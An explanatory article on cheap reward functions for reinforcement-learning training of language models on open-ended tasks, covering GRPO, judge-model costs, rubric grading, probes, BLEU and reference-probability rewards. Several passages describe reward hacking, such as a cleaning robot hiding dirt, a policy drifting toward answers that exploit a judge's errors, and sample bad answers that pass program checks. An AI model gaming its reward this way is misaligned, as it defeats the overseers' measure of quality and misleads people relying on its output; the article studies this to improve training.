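# Cheap-to-evaluate reward functions for open-ended tasks without known correct answers

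## What does it mean to train a model without a known correct answer?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The method is most straightforward when a computer can check the output exactly, as with a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests. Much of what people ask of these models can't be checked this way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 56.4% for the share of real use that involves open-ended generation, such as advice, explanation, brainstorming and fiction.

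An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no answer key. The example used throughout this text is the prompt "explain to a patient, in under 150 words, what a blood-pressure reading of 150/95 means". Many different texts would do this well, so a computer cannot grade an answer by comparing it with a single correct one. A doctor could grade each attempt sensibly, but a training run produces far more attempts than doctors can read. Training therefore relies on a proxy reward, a score that takes less work to produce and approximates true quality.

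### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer it produces during training a rollout. A reward function is any procedure that turns a prompt and an answer into a number. It may be a few lines of code, a second model, or a person with a marking sheet. In each round of training, the policy produces several answers to the same prompt, the reward function scores them, and an update adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

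One widely used algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect on a given prompt. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group as the expectation. For each answer *i* in a group of *G* answers with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, it computes an advantage:

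A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean. Suppose that the policy produces four answers to the blood-pressure prompt and that a reward function gives them these made-up scores out of ten:

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, calm and plain; advises a repeat measurement | 9 | +3 | +1.00 |
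| Correct, but full of medical terms | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Correct and plain, but with no advice on what to do next | 7 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Tells the patient that the reading is normal | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3. The update raises the probability of the three answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the fourth, in proportion to the numbers in the last column. To keep each update small, the algorithm clips the change in an answer's probability, so moving it beyond a set ratio brings no further gain. It also adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from a reference copy of the model.

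In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. Even if the fourth answer contains an excellent sentence on what the two figures measure, the update makes that sentence less likely along with the false one. The policy learns to separate good sentences from bad ones only over many groups, because good sentences appear more often in answers that score well.

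The formula also determines which errors in a reward function matter. Adding two points to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so a grader that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, but one that ranks the answers in the wrong order does. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt apart from the effect of the drift penalty. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a common remedy: keep a store of answers with nonzero advantages and update only when the store is full. Nearly equal scores can turn noise in the grader into large advantages. With scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last answer receives an advantage of about 1.73, larger than that of the answer scored 9 in the table, though the 0.1-point difference may be noise. Motwani and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean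 but does not divide by the standard deviation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that practitioners run GRPO with many answers per prompt because each answer's value is entirely relative to the others. To train its reasoning model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need about 177,000 hours. DeepSeek could score them because the questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where code can check the answers.

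### Three cases

"No known correct answer" covers two situations that allow different remedies, but writers often merge them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the distinctions that separate them. Including tasks that have an exact check, there are three cases.

When a task has an exact check, success is verifiable and experts agree on it. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp. Examples include maths problems with a known final answer and code with a good set of tests. The reward for these tasks is called a verifiable reward, and any remaining faults in it come from the check, for example when a test suite misses a bug.

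In the next case there is no answer key, but people can tell good answers from bad. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which is easy to judge but hard to write down as a rule. They put writing in the same class, and the blood-pressure explanation belongs there too, at least when a doctor judges it. Trustworthy grading is available but expensive, so developers can use it occasionally to check whether the cheap score has become unreliable.

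Grading of this kind is also harder to reduce to one number. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on open-ended tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, since an answer can satisfy some parts of a request and miss others. In the table, one answer has a fault in its vocabulary and another has a fault in its content, yet both scored 7.

In the last case, even careful human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise, and their examples come mostly from research, where someone must decide what a set of results implies. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Hiring more physicists in 1880 to grade papers on the aether would have increased confidence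 in the wrong grades. Spending more on human judgement does little when the judges share the same error, though it helps when judgement is scarce. A later section covers this problem.

In practice, engineers merge the last two cases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, divides tasks into easy-to-verify ones, which it grades with rules or test cases, and hard-to-verify ones, which it grades with a language model given written criteria. This is reasonable for choosing a tool, since the same tool serves both kinds of hard task, but it leaves open whether a human audit would notice if the tool failed. The distinction between the two cases also affects what past success proves. Language models have become good at some tasks without answer keys, such as writing, and some people infer that further training will carry over to all such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues reply that humans can give a reliable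 signal on writing, so success there is little evidence of success on tasks where they cannot.

Which case a task falls into depends on who is judging. A patient with no medical training may find the fourth answer in the table clear and reassuring, and give it full marks. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks like this, which are easy for an expert and hard for a layperson, to test better methods of supervision, because the expert's verdict shows whether a method has helped the layperson. A single task can also fall into more than one case. Code can count the 150 words, and a doctor can judge whether the explanation is accurate and clear. But even an experienced doctor can be confidently wrong about whether it will lead this patient to have the reading checked again next month, because that is a prediction about behaviour.

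If training only on tasks with an exact check also improved open-ended answers, open-ended tasks would not need a reward of their own. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by combining two kinds of reward with several sources of training prompts. It measured open-ended quality partly with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor. Models trained with an exact verifier as the reward scored 29.9 when the prompts were mathematics problems and 35.1 when they were questions gathered from the Web. Another model, trained on 46 times as many Web prompts, scored only 30.3. Models trained with a learned reward model, which scores answers based on preference data, scored 34.3 with mathematics prompts and 61.2 when all the prompts were ordinary chat requests. So open-ended quality improved much only when both the reward and the prompts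 were open-ended. A model also did the final judging, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Still, the verifier-trained models scored low with every source of prompts, which suggests that exact checks alone are not enough.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. One of them, which it called scalable oversight, arises when an objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want an office that would please the user after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training attempt, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy on entering the room or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot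 that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both checks.

That last behaviour is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality, or while lowering it. Amodei and colleagues treated reward hacking as a separate problem, but they saw that easy-to-evaluate signals make it worse, because the thorough inspection would catch problems that the quick look misses.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for studying this problem. The agent (the system that learns by acting) receives its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes, or complete attempts at the task, but is evaluated on the true reward from all of them. The rewarded episodes can be a random sample, or the agent can request the reward on the episodes where it would learn most from it, which the paper described as the more interesting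 version. The obvious baseline is to learn only from the rewarded episodes, but this is generally very slow. The research question was whether an agent could learn almost as quickly and robustly as one that received the reward every time. A first experiment might supply the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that an important part of the answer is to find proxies that predict the true reward and to learn when each one is reliable. A cleaning robot could learn from a few detailed evaluations that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the verdict fairly well, and later that a check for visible dirt is easier and predicts it nearly as well. The paper also suggests training a model to predict the reward and using its estimates in episodes where the true reward isn't observed, with less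 weight on uncertain estimates. Learned reward models for language use much the same approach. How best to use the few detailed evaluations is still unresolved.

In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for the problem with large neural networks. In their modified version of the problem, the reward is freely available in some settings and missing in others, as when a self-driving car trains on closed courses and then has to learn on city streets. Their method first trains a policy where the reward is known. It then uses that policy's runs as demonstrations to infer a reward function for the remaining settings, while training a new policy there. On simulated control tasks, this worked better than using the original policy unchanged or fitting a reward predictor to the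 known rewards alone. The method assumes that both groups of settings come from the same distribution. That assumption is less likely to hold for a language model in training, because its answers change with every update and move away from the ones people originally graded.

### Why a cheap score can work

A proxy reward is practical only if grading an answer takes less skill or time than writing it, as is true of many tasks. The researcher Jason Wei made this point in the widely quoted *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A sudoku solver, for example, has to try many candidates against the constraints, while anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Wei also claims that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

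He defines "verifiable" by five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check correlates closely with quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are instead of only passing or failing them. Doctors would largely agree on what a good explanation of a blood pressure reading of 150/95 contains, and could rank several, but they could not check an answer in seconds or check thousands at a time. A cheap-to-evaluate reward function can do both, but its scores correlate less closely with quality than the doctors' judgments would.

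Wei's main evidence for the law is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI systems have so far solved them. He also remarks that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. His point that people can improve the asymmetry by preparation is better supported. Marking a maths competition is trivial with the answer key, and checking code is quick once someone has written thorough tests. Much of the work on rewards for open-ended tasks is this kind of preparation.

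An answer can also be harder to check than to produce. Wei gives the example of a diet: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this benefits the general population. Similarly, a policy answering the blood-pressure prompt can take a second to claim that a certain herbal tea will lower the reading within a month, but a grader may need a clinical trial to find out whether the claim is true. Without one, the grader will judge the claim by how plausible it sounds.

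Wei is concerned with the effort of checking an answer, but training also needs the check to be right often enough. Motwani and colleagues make this second requirement precise with what they call the generation-verification gap. When a model produces several answers to a prompt and picks the one it ranks highest, the gap is the average quality of the picked answer minus the average quality of one chosen at random. If the gap is positive, the model can use its own judgement to improve its output.

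They tested this on short fiction with two small open models, of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model compared all its stories for a prompt in pairs and selected the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then judged the selected story against others from the same small model. The selected stories won more than half the time even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. Because GPT-5.2 was the standard of quality, the experiment strictly shows that the small models' choices agree with a better model's. In a later test, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with its own judgements as the reward, and human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original's 70.5% of the time.

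When a judge chooses between two answers, the gap is the average difference in quality between two answers from the policy, multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy in picking the better one exceeds 50%. Pairs that differ more in quality count for more in that accuracy. Suppose that half of a policy's answers have quality 0.8 and half 0.4. Two random answers differ half the time, by 0.4, so the average difference is 0.2. If the judge picks the better answer 75% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and choosing with the judge raises average quality from 0.60 to 0.65. Motwani and colleagues also prove that, for a small and idealised training update with the judge's win rates as the reward, true quality rises in proportion to this gap, so training can improve the policy even if the judge is wrong a quarter of the time.

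The proof holds only for the current policy, and training changes the policy. Its answers may become so similar in quality that the average difference falls to zero. They may improve until the judge can no longer tell which is better, and then the margin disappears. The policy may also drift towards answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge in the example came to pick the better answer only 40% of the time, the gap would be −0.02, and each further update would make the explanations slightly worse while the judge continued to prefer them.

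## What does it cost to score answers during training?

The evaluation cost of a reward function is the computing time, money or human time it takes to score one answer. A score that costs almost nothing once can still be expensive in training, because a run needs so many of them. The total is a product of six numbers:

total cost = prompts per step × answers per prompt × steps × criteria × votes × cost per call

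A call is one request to the scorer, which is usually a judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. The number of criteria is 1 if the judge gives each answer a single overall mark. It is higher if the judge makes a separate call for each item in a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt. Votes are repeats of the same call, whose scores developers average to reduce noise.

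Suppose developers train a policy on health questions like the blood-pressure prompt for 500 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, which produces 128,000 answers. Giving each answer one overall mark takes 128,000 judge calls. Grading ten criteria separately, such as whether the answer advises a repeat measurement and whether it avoids medical jargon, takes 1.28 million calls, or 3.84 million with three votes on each criterion.

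Some of this scoring is wasted, because a group in which every answer gets the same score has no effect on the policy but costs as much to score as any other group. If a quarter of the groups are tied, the developers pay for 32,000 wasted scores.

### Money, GPU-hours and waiting time

Developers who rent the judge from another company pay for the text it reads and writes. At a made-up price of a tenth of a cent per call, the run above would cost $128 with overall marks, $1,280 with ten criteria and $3,840 with three votes on each. Developers who run the judge themselves need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run language models, and count the cost in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for an hour, whether or not it is in use. Developers also measure wall-clock time, which is how long the run takes from start to finish.

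Wall-clock time and GPU-hours can give quite different measures of how much a judge adds to training. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions have known answers, so an exact match provides the main reward, and a judge grades only the individual rounds of searching. Adding the judge increased training from 8.8 hours on 4 GPUs to 11.7 hours on 5 GPUs, one of which was reserved for the judge. Wang and colleagues consider this 33% increase in wall-clock time manageable, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

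### How long rubric grading takes

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed timings for an open-ended task. It introduced RuscaRL, a training method in which a judge grades answers against a rubric and the policy sees parts of the same rubric while writing. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, with all the criteria in view for the first, none for the last, and an intermediate number for the others. This help fades out about a fifth of the way through training, so that the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Grading works as in other rubric-based training, and Zhou and colleagues report a comparable running time.

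The main medical experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a machine with eight H200 GPUs, while the judge, Qwen3-32B, ran on a second machine. Each step used 64 prompts, 8 answers per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria, which required an average of 5,888 calls to the judge. Writing the answers took about 40 seconds, scoring them about 60 and updating the policy about 15, so scoring took just over half of each 115-second step.

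The policy went through 4,500 prompts five times. The prompts came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with a rubric for each. That comes to about 2.07 million calls over some 350 steps. At 115 seconds per step, the run would last about 11 hours, including nearly 6 hours of scoring. At the same scoring speed, the 1.28 million calls in the example above would take about 3.6 hours.

Zhou and colleagues say the rubric roughly doubles the cost of training. That is true of the time each step takes, but GPU-hours increase more if the judge's machine also has eight GPUs. A step with scoring then reserves 16 GPUs for 115 seconds, or 1,840 GPU-seconds, about four times the 440 for a step without scoring. Half of those 1,840 GPU-seconds are idle, because the policy's machine waits while the judge works and the judge's machine waits the rest of the time.

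### Scoring while the policy is still writing

Much of this waiting is avoidable. Answers to a batch of prompts don't all finish at once, so the system can send each one to the judge as soon as it is complete, while the policy continues with the others. Only the update has to wait for all the scores, because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. Zhou and colleagues give this formula for the length of a step with overlapped scoring:

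step time = max(rollout time, reward time) + update time

With their figures, a step with overlap takes max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds, down from 115. They also tried a lighter judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which cut the scoring time from 60 seconds to 18. It has almost as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation. A step with this judge would take 73 seconds without overlap and max(40, 18) + 15 = 55 seconds with it, the same as a step with no scoring.

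The formula slightly underestimates the step time, because the last answer still has to be graded after writing ends. Once scoring takes less time than writing, a faster judge doesn't shorten the step. Developers who want to keep the 32-billion-parameter judge could instead run it on more GPUs. If scoring speeds up in proportion to the number of GPUs, using twelve instead of eight would cut scoring from 60 seconds to 40, and the step to 55. But even when scoring overlaps with writing and the step takes 55 seconds, adding a second machine of eight GPUs doubles the GPU-hours.

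The lighter judge also produced a worse policy. Zhou and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each of five judges and tested the results on 500 held-out HealthBench questions, using GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. They also compared each judge's verdicts with those of human experts on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

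| Judge used in training | Scoring time per step | Agreement with experts (kappa) | HealthBench score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not reported | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 18 s | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 s | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | not reported | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | not reported | 0.80 | 56.6 |

The drop from 56.4 to 48.9 seems substantial, although Zhou and colleagues call it slight. The untrained policy scored 23.4, so training with the lighter judge lost nearly a quarter of the improvement. The 7.5-point loss is also larger than the 4.4-point gain from RuscaRL's own innovation over ordinary rubric training, which scored 52.0 with the 32-billion-parameter judge. However, the much larger judges at the upper end of the table added almost nothing.

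Agreement with experts would have been a poor guide to this choice of judge. The lighter judge and gpt-oss-120B have the same kappa with experts, but the policies trained with them differ by 7.7 points. Kappa was measured on a fixed set of answers, but during training the judge has to grade whatever the policy learns to write.

### Judges that sit idle

Scoring can take much less than half of a training step. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the training of a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 GPUs, with 128 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Scoring took 7% of the time, writing the answers 71% and updating the policy 22%. The judge was much smaller than RuscaRL's, and answers could be up to about 16,000 tokens long, four times RuscaRL's limit. Three quarters of the answers were under about 1,100 tokens, but the whole system had to wait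 for the few longest ones.

In the same measurements, running tests on code took 13% of the step, nearly twice the judge's share. Some generated programs run for a very long time or never finish, so the system stops each test at a time limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the limit was 30 seconds. About 5% of prompts reached it, and everything else had to wait for programs that would score zero. Their system, RollPacker, sets the limit at 1.5 times the longest run of any correct program so far, but never below 2 seconds or above 30. On a coding task, this made writing and scoring together 1.6 times as fast on average.

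For judges, the main waste comes from underused GPUs. Training systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs, such as a quarter, for the judge so that it doesn't slow down other work. Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its processing capacity on average. Usage is low because answers reach the judge a few at a time, and a GPU is efficient only when it processes many together.

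RollPacker therefore runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs. Neither fully uses a GPU's processors, so they can share them, but the policy uses most of the memory to keep track of the answers it is writing. RollPacker therefore keeps most of the judge's layers in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each to the GPU shortly before it is needed, while the GPU is computing an earlier layer. For the longest answers, copying and computing at the same time made scoring up to 1.4 times as fast as doing one after the other.

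Gao and colleagues also measured the speedup from overlapped scoring on a mixture of mathematics, coding and judged questions. Training was 1.48 times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter policy, 1.35 times with a 14-billion one and 1.18 times with a 32-billion one. The larger policies were also allowed longer answers, so writing took up more of the step and there was less scoring time to overlap with it. The formula above predicts that training would be 1.53 times as fast for RuscaRL, where scoring is the longest part of the step.

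### Scoring every step of a long task

An agent that searches or uses other tools may take many steps before it answers. Scoring only the final result gives every step the same credit. Scoring each step separately gives the policy more to learn from, but multiplies the number of judge calls by the number of steps. If each of the 128,000 attempts in the example had six steps, scoring them would take 768,000 judge calls, even with only one score per step.

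The calls also get longer, because the judge usually needs to read the earlier steps to grade a later one. In Wang and colleagues' search experiments, the judge has to see the earlier searches to decide whether a new one found useful information that the agent didn't already have. If every step adds the same amount of text, grading each of *T* steps means reading T(T + 1)/2 steps' worth in total. This is 21 for a six-step attempt and 1,275 for a fifty-step one, whereas a judge that reads the whole attempt once at the end reads 6 or 50. Storing the computation for text the judge has already read can avoid part of this repetition.

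The gain from extra judging can be quite small. Wang and colleagues' method, CW-GRPO, uses the judge only on successful attempts. A search round counts as useful if it found new, relevant evidence and the agent's reasoning was sound. The useful rounds share the attempt's advantage, and the others receive none. CW-GRPO therefore differs from ordinary GRPO only when the judge rejects a round, which happened in about 2,200 of the roughly 15,800 search rounds in successful attempts during training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers rose from 29.9% with ordinary GRPO to 31.4%. Whether that is worth 66% more GPU-hours depends on what else the developers could do with them. A useful comparison would be to train ordinary GRPO for longer.

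Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, avoid the judge altogether. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal states, and earlier research had found that these carry information about whether the output is correct. A probe is a small formula that reads this information. PAIR's first probe takes the model's internal state **h** at the end of a step and computes

s₁ = σ(**w**₁ · **h** + b₁)

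where **w**₁ is a list of learned weights, b₁ is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since the policy has already computed **h**, the only additional work is a weighted sum. Someone does have to label steps as correct or incorrect to fit the weights, but only once, before training begins.

Kim and colleagues found that probes of this kind tend to measure whether a step fits with what came before, which is a good sign only if the earlier steps were right. After a mistake, the probe gives a high score to a step that continues the mistake and a low score to one that corrects it. In a test built from such cases, probes of internal states did no better than chance, and some did worse. Attention statistics, which record how much weight the model gives to different parts of the preceding text, were more reliable after mistakes but less accurate otherwise. PAIR therefore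 adds a second probe that computes a corrected score from these statistics and s₁.

They compared this with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, that graded every step from 1 to 10. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the tasks came from GTA and ToolBench, two collections of tool-use problems. The table shows the share of tasks the trained policies completed.

| Reward used in training | GTA | ToolBench |
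|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple probe of the last internal state | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging every step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

Results varied by about 3 to 6 percentage points between repeated runs, so PAIR's lead over the judge on GTA is weak evidence that it is better. The lead also depends on comparing each step's score with the average for the attempt so far. With the raw score as the reward, PAIR completed 23.0% and 41.5% of tasks, slightly fewer than the judge. Matching a judge with almost no compute per score would still be valuable, but the simple probe, which needs just as little compute, did no better than giving no reward for individual steps.

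These were tool-use tasks, where a step can be labeled as correct. A probe for the blood-pressure explanation would first need doctors to label many explanations, and it would learn only what their labels captured. PAIR also fits its probes to the policy before training, and training then changes the internal states that the probes read.

### Designing for a limited budget

Most ways of cutting the cost reduce one factor in the formula. Developers can use a smaller judge, as in the RuscaRL experiments, or train a small judge to imitate a larger one, which a later section covers. They can also limit how much the judge writes. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, so it gave a short explanation and a verdict without first writing a long chain of thought. They used the more expensive GPT-4.1 only to test the finished policies on medical questions, which takes far fewer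 calls than training.

Repeated votes are often the easiest thing to cut. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time but takes three times as many judge calls. The real improvement is usually smaller, because a model that misreads an answer once is likely to misread it the same way again. RuscaRL uses a single verdict for each criterion.

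Cutting criteria is riskier. To imitate incomplete rubrics, Zhou and colleagues deleted a random half of the criteria before training, which also halves the number of calls. The HealthBench score fell from 56.4 to 48.1, about as much as with the lighter judge. The policy no longer receives a reward for behavior that only the deleted criteria covered.

A judge can instead grade all the criteria in one call. If the judge's instructions take 700 tokens, the prompt and answer 250, and each of ten criteria 30, the judge reads 9,800 tokens over ten separate calls but only 1,250 in one combined call. The proportional saving in time is smaller, because the judge still has to write ten verdicts, and writing a token takes longer than reading one. Combining the criteria may also affect the grades, since a judge that has just graded an answer highly for accuracy may then give it a higher grade for clarity.

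Shortening what the judge reads helps most with agents, whose records can be very long. The judge could read only the last few steps, or only the final result. For the 150-word explanation, there is little to cut and most of what the judge reads is its own instructions, so it is better to look for criteria that don't need a judge. For example, checking the 150-word limit with a program removes one criterion from the rubric and saves 128,000 judge calls over the run.

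## How much can a program or a reference text check?

Some requirements of an open-ended task are exact, such as the 150-word limit in the blood-pressure prompt. Developers can test these with program checks, which are deterministic code that uses no model. Common checks cover length, format, required or forbidden words, and whether citations point to something that exists. The table applies five of them to the blood-pressure prompt and gives a bad answer that passes each one.

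| What the developers want | What the program tests | A bad answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A short explanation | Fewer than 150 words | "Your reading is normal." |
| Both figures explained | Contains "150" and "95" | "150/95 is a healthy reading." |
| Advice to measure again | Contains "repeat" or "again" | "You needn't have it measured again." |
| Plain language | Contains no word from a list of medical terms | "Your blood is too heavy for your veins." |
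| A trustworthy source | The link leads to an existing page | A link to a real page about diabetes |

A single wrong sentence can pass the first four checks: "A reading of 150/95 is normal, so there is no need to measure it again." Word lists also reject good answers. "Have a nurse check it next week" is sound advice, but it contains neither "repeat" nor "again".

A check also stops providing a training signal once the policy always passes it, because it then adds the same amount to every answer's score. It is still useful as one part of a larger reward, since it discourages the policy from drifting back to longer answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, combined code and a judge in this way for one of their comparison runs. The judge decided whether the final answer was correct, while code gave −0.5 to an answer in the wrong format and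 subtracted up to 0.5 from one whose length differed from the reference answer's. The length rule suits answers of a few words, but on the blood-pressure prompt it would penalise a clear 80-word explanation because the reference has 140. A later section covers checklists that mix code with a judge.

Even when a question has a correct answer, code often fails to recognise it. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various rewards separated correct answers from incorrect ones, using eight human-labelled answers to each of 50 maths prompts and 50 general ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting half, so guessing would get 0.5. A rule-based check reached 0.95 on maths but only 0.61 on the general questions. Its main fault was rejecting correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. *Reinforcement Learning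 with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A typical rule would give zero to "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

Exact matching can be a good training signal even though it rejects many correct answers. Xiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. With a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 30.8 to 46.5. Training with a more tolerant rule-based check raised it to 47.6, and training with a judge raised it to 47.7. Exact matching works here because the answers it accepts are almost always right and the policy produces enough of them to learn from. This requires short answers. No policy will reproduce a doctor's 150-word explanation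 word for word, so every score, and therefore every advantage, would be zero.

### Word overlap

Longer answers need a comparison that gives partial credit. The oldest kind counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is one answer known to be good. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, a formula from machine translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

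Here p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference. With several references, a sequence counts if it occurs in any of them.

BLEU measures overlap in wording, not meaning. If a reference contains "your reading is higher than normal", the false sentence "your reading is lower than normal" shares five of its six words and three of its five word pairs with the reference, while the true sentence "this is a raised blood pressure" shares one word and no pairs.

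BLEU can agree with human preferences nearly as often as a reward model does. On 889 prompts from users of a public chatbot site, BLEU with five model-written references picked the answer that the user preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. BLEU's agreement depends heavily on the quality of the references, and it fell to 60.9%, below the length rule, with a single reference from a very small model.

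Chang and colleagues then trained models on 5,000 prompts, mostly about writing, with BLEU as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when it was trained with the reward model. Human evaluators also rated the two approaches about equally. But a model can be trained to imitate the references without any reward. Imitation raised the Qwen model's score only to 40.0, though a Llama model scored slightly higher with imitation (33.2) than with BLEU (32.2).

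Scoring with BLEU was up to 48 times as fast as scoring with the reward model. A whole run speeds up much less when scoring takes up only a small part of each step, as in the RollPacker measurements.

### The probability of the reference answer

A language model's own probabilities can also provide the reward. VeriFree, a method by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. The policy writes its reasoning in response to a prompt, and the training code then puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The policy reads the combined text once and assigns a probability to each token of the reference. The product of these probabilities is the reward. Reading a short answer takes far less computation than writing one, and the GPUs don't need to hold a second model.

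This reward follows from the ordinary one in a few lines. Write π(y | x, z) for the probability that the policy answers *y* after the reasoning *z*, E for an average over what the policy might write, and 1(y = y\*) for a check that returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training with the check maximises

J = E_z [ E_y [ 1(y = y\*) ] ]

= E_z [ Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1(y = y\*) ]

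= E_z [ π(y\* | x, z) ]

An exact check gives every answer except the reference a reward of 0, so the expected reward is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer. If that probability is 30% after some piece of reasoning, an exact check scores each sampled answer 0 or 1 and averages 0.3 over many samples, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. VeriFree's updates therefore have the same average as those from an exact check, but less noise.

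The derivation requires a single correct answer in a single format. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After one piece of reasoning, the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.3 and "1.6" with probability 0.6, so it would be right 90% of the time. After another, it would write "8/5" with probability 0.5 and a wrong answer otherwise. VeriFree gives these rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, so it rewards the second more even though it leads to a wrong answer half the time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues improved results slightly by adding equivalent correct answers to their maths data.

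The update makes reasoning with a positive advantage more likely and trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. The weight keeps the policy from learning to write answers that contradict its reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference is 6, the probability of "6" is low, so the policy gets little training to write "6" after an argument for 7.

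### Averages in place of products

Zhou, Liu and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The product of the probabilities the policy gives the reference tokens shrinks with every token. For a reference of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. One improbable token can also dominate the product. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product is 0.072 and the mean is 0.6. If the last probability falls to 0.01, the product drops tenfold, to 0.0072, but the mean only falls to 0.57. The improbable token may just be a synonym, such as "raised" where the policy gave "high" a higher probability.

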